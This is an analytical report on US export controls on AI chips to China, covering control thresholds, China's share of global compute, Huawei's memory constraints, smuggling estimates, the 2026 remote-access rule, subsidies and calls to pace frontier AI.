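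The first rule covered chips with a score of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections, kept the arithmetic speed almost unchanged, and sold the resulting A800 and H800 to China for about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this by dropping the connection test. It also added a limit on the score per square millimeter of chip, because buyers could otherwise have combined many smaller chips.

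Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold for a lower tier of controls. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it is much better at inference than one would expect from its score.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for fast, well-connected chips going to China |
| October 2023 | New limits on speed and density, covering more countries |
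| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 |
| May 2026 | Guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies |
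| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and licenses for more countries |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) was the largest loosening of export controls. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse applications to export advanced chips to China. They now consider applications for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits include AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, but exclude Nvidia's B200, which scores about 36,000. An exporter may send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers, and must certify that the sale will not delay any American order.

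If a limit stays fixed, the chips it permits fall further behind the best ones every year. A score of 4,800 was slightly below that of the A100, Nvidia's best chip on general sale in early 2022, but is about 9% of the B300's score.

### China's share before and after

China has a small share of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two countries were about level at the start of 2020, according to data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). The first two rows of the table are shares calculated from those data, and the third comes from Pilz and colleagues.

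| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known capacity, January 2020 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Known capacity, December 2020 | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Chips added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |

The fall is weaker evidence that the controls worked than it seems, because ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the first rule and American companies then began to spend far more on chips. They probably would have done so without any controls, and that alone would have reduced China's share. The United States was also already growing faster than China in 2020.

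Comparing China with countries that faced few or no restrictions gives different answers depending on the data. In the inventory of AI supercomputers, these countries' share fell from 23% to 10%, proportionally as much as China's, so the controls seem to have had no additional effect. In the chip data, their share fell only to 18% while China's fell to 10%, so the controls seem to have had a large effect.

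The chip data deserve more weight because they cover far more hardware, and Chinese owners may have hidden many of their machines from the inventory. But neither comparison can show how many chips China would have bought if the United States had allowed it. China has large internet companies that would probably have joined the spending boom, while Europe and Japan have few, and some of the other countries also needed licenses.

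The controls have had no visible effect on the world's growth rate. New capacity has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, with the controls in force throughout. When memory and packaging limit production, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another buyer. The condition that exports must not delay American orders follows the same reasoning. The controls therefore test whether hardware can be denied to one country. No government has tried to use the few key suppliers to slow growth worldwide.

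### Where the controls bind

The effect is easier to see in individual Chinese products. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will sell the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Because China can't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, its best manufacturer fits only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does.

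The shortage of high-bandwidth memory is more serious for now. The next table gives the estimated memory supply for Huawei's 2026 chips.

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary kinds, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

In 2025 Huawei's best chip used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei can no longer easily get these, so it uses inferior substitutes. This is more direct evidence of an effect than any change in national shares. The finding that memory limits Huawei's production partly follows from the method, since Epoch AI calculated production from memory supplies. But Epoch AI's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expected.

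The same controls have helped Huawei sell its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power by early 2026 because official Nvidia exports had paused after the H20 restriction. The Chinese government prolonged the pause by restricting H20 imports after Washington had lifted its ban, so Chinese policy caused part of the recent fall in Nvidia's sales.

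Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the result at a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 170 MW of computing equipment, with the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. Its computing power was 7% of Colossus 2's in early November 2026, and about 5.5% by the end of the month, after Colossus 2 had expanded.

Horinger had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity because it had 18% of the power and got about 40% as much computing from each megawatt. Colossus 2 then had 946 MW of equipment, according to Epoch AI. Inferior chips explain the lower computing per megawatt. The smaller amount of power may reflect a shortage of chips, but it may also reflect less money or a decision to build many smaller sites, so Horinger can't stand in for China as a whole. Horinger's hardware was also expensive, at an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per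 H100-equivalent, compared with roughly $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle.

LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500, is the best evidence against the effectiveness of American export controls. The controls restrict the supply of parts for supercomputers in China, and define a supercomputer as a system that fits within a set volume and can do at least 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine's peak is 27 times that speed, and its processors are Chinese. The controls evidently didn't stop China from building a leading scientific machine, although it may have arrived later or cost more because of them. But LineShine contains no AI chips, so it is weak evidence about whether China can replace Nvidia.

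### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The first of its two methods was to add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legal supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

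The researchers then adjusted for false reports and for undetected smuggling. They assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a middle value of 25%, and this guess causes most of the uncertainty. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each. The two methods gave middle values of 530,000 and 700,000. The second method relies heavily on earlier work by the think tank CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, so its agreement with that work is weak confirmation.

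Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may have held other chips, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

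By the end of 2025, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggling increased that total by roughly half and raised China's share of the world total from about 6% to 9%. Even with the smuggled chips, China had far less hardware than the United States.

Price gives Chinese buyers a reason to smuggle, since legal chips have cost them more than twice as much as smuggled ones for the same training compute. Before the April 2025 restriction, they had spent almost $18 billion on H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, or $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The diverted Supermicro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, and smuggled equipment typically sells for 1.5 to 2 times that. Some buyers wanted the H20 for its memory, which this comparison leaves out.

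Chinese companies could also generally rent chips legally in other countries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May that sellers need a license to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. Officials disagreed about whether the license had always been required.

The November 2026 rule also covers use of the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That equals about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak performance, they could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, about 0.5% of what it took to train Grok 4.

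The rule counts data centers that share work over a network as one, which directly addresses the problem of distributed training. Customers might still rent smaller amounts at many unconnected sites, but that would suit inference better than training. The rule covers chips already abroad if their owner changes how they are used (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). It also requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It took effect on 19 November, too recently for anyone to have measured the results.

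### Subsidies

Governments also try to attract hardware with subsidies. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories, not much more than the capital cost of New Carlisle. TSMC received up to $6.6 billion for factories in Arizona that it then expected to cost more than $65 billion. It had announced the first factory in May 2020, two years before the law, on the understanding that the government would help, and began volume production there in late 2024. The subsidy probably influenced where TSMC built, but it is much harder to show that it increased the world's supply of advanced chips, because TSMC might otherwise have built the same capacity in Taiwan.

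China's government has led a large program of regional computing centers. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflop/s at 16 bits in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. It also cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC of 2,782 exaflop/s by 2028, which implies growth of only about 1.4× a year from the end of 2025. Even with public money for buildings and chips, China can't quickly replace the chip-printing machines and memory that foreign suppliers won't sell it.

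The European Commission wants to support up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all the chips were as fast as a B300, the five sites together would have about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 already has. The program could give European researchers and companies much better access to computing, but it would hardly change the global trend.

### Calls to pace frontier AI

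In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Later that month the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, the Associated Press reported. None of these steps limits how many chips companies may buy or how large their data centers may be. Coordination on pace could include such a limit, but the companies haven't agreed on one.

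OpenAI's pauses in training during August and September also changed only how it used its hardware. A company that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers, and its suppliers keep delivering more. If a developer paused for six months while its capacity grew 2.5× a year, it would resume with about 1.6× as much hardware and could quickly make up part of the lost time. A pause may still be worthwhile if researchers use it to make the next model safer.

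Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger measures that would act on hardware directly, such as physical limits on the connections between chips to prevent buyers from assembling them into very large clusters. Some of these measures still need basic research. The Texas pause on grid connections also affects hardware, although its purpose is to protect the grid.

### Forecasting after an intervention

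The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behavior when the rules change. For example, Huawei's output is expected to nearly double, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but about a third of the 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out that year. Projecting the same growth into later years would mistake a one-time response to export controls for a trend.

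Attempts to steer the growth cause the largest errors in forecasts for a single country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States allowed three million H200s into China in 2026. The chips would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and would more than double the roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025. One licensing decision could therefore cause a larger error in a forecast for China than several years of ordinary variation in the trend.

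The world total is much less sensitive to restrictions on China. Even if China had received no chips and nobody else had bought its share, the total would be only about 10% lower, equivalent to six weeks of growth at 2.5× a year. The effect would be larger if governments restricted the main suppliers' output or their largest customers, but past data don't show how large.

People who build data centers abroad have to forecast American policy on AI chips as well as the hardware. That policy changed eight times between December 2024 and November 2026, while a gigawatt site takes one to 3.6 years to build. A developer who started work in Malaysia in mid-2025, expecting Chinese customers, could now need a license for both the chips and the customers before the site is finished.
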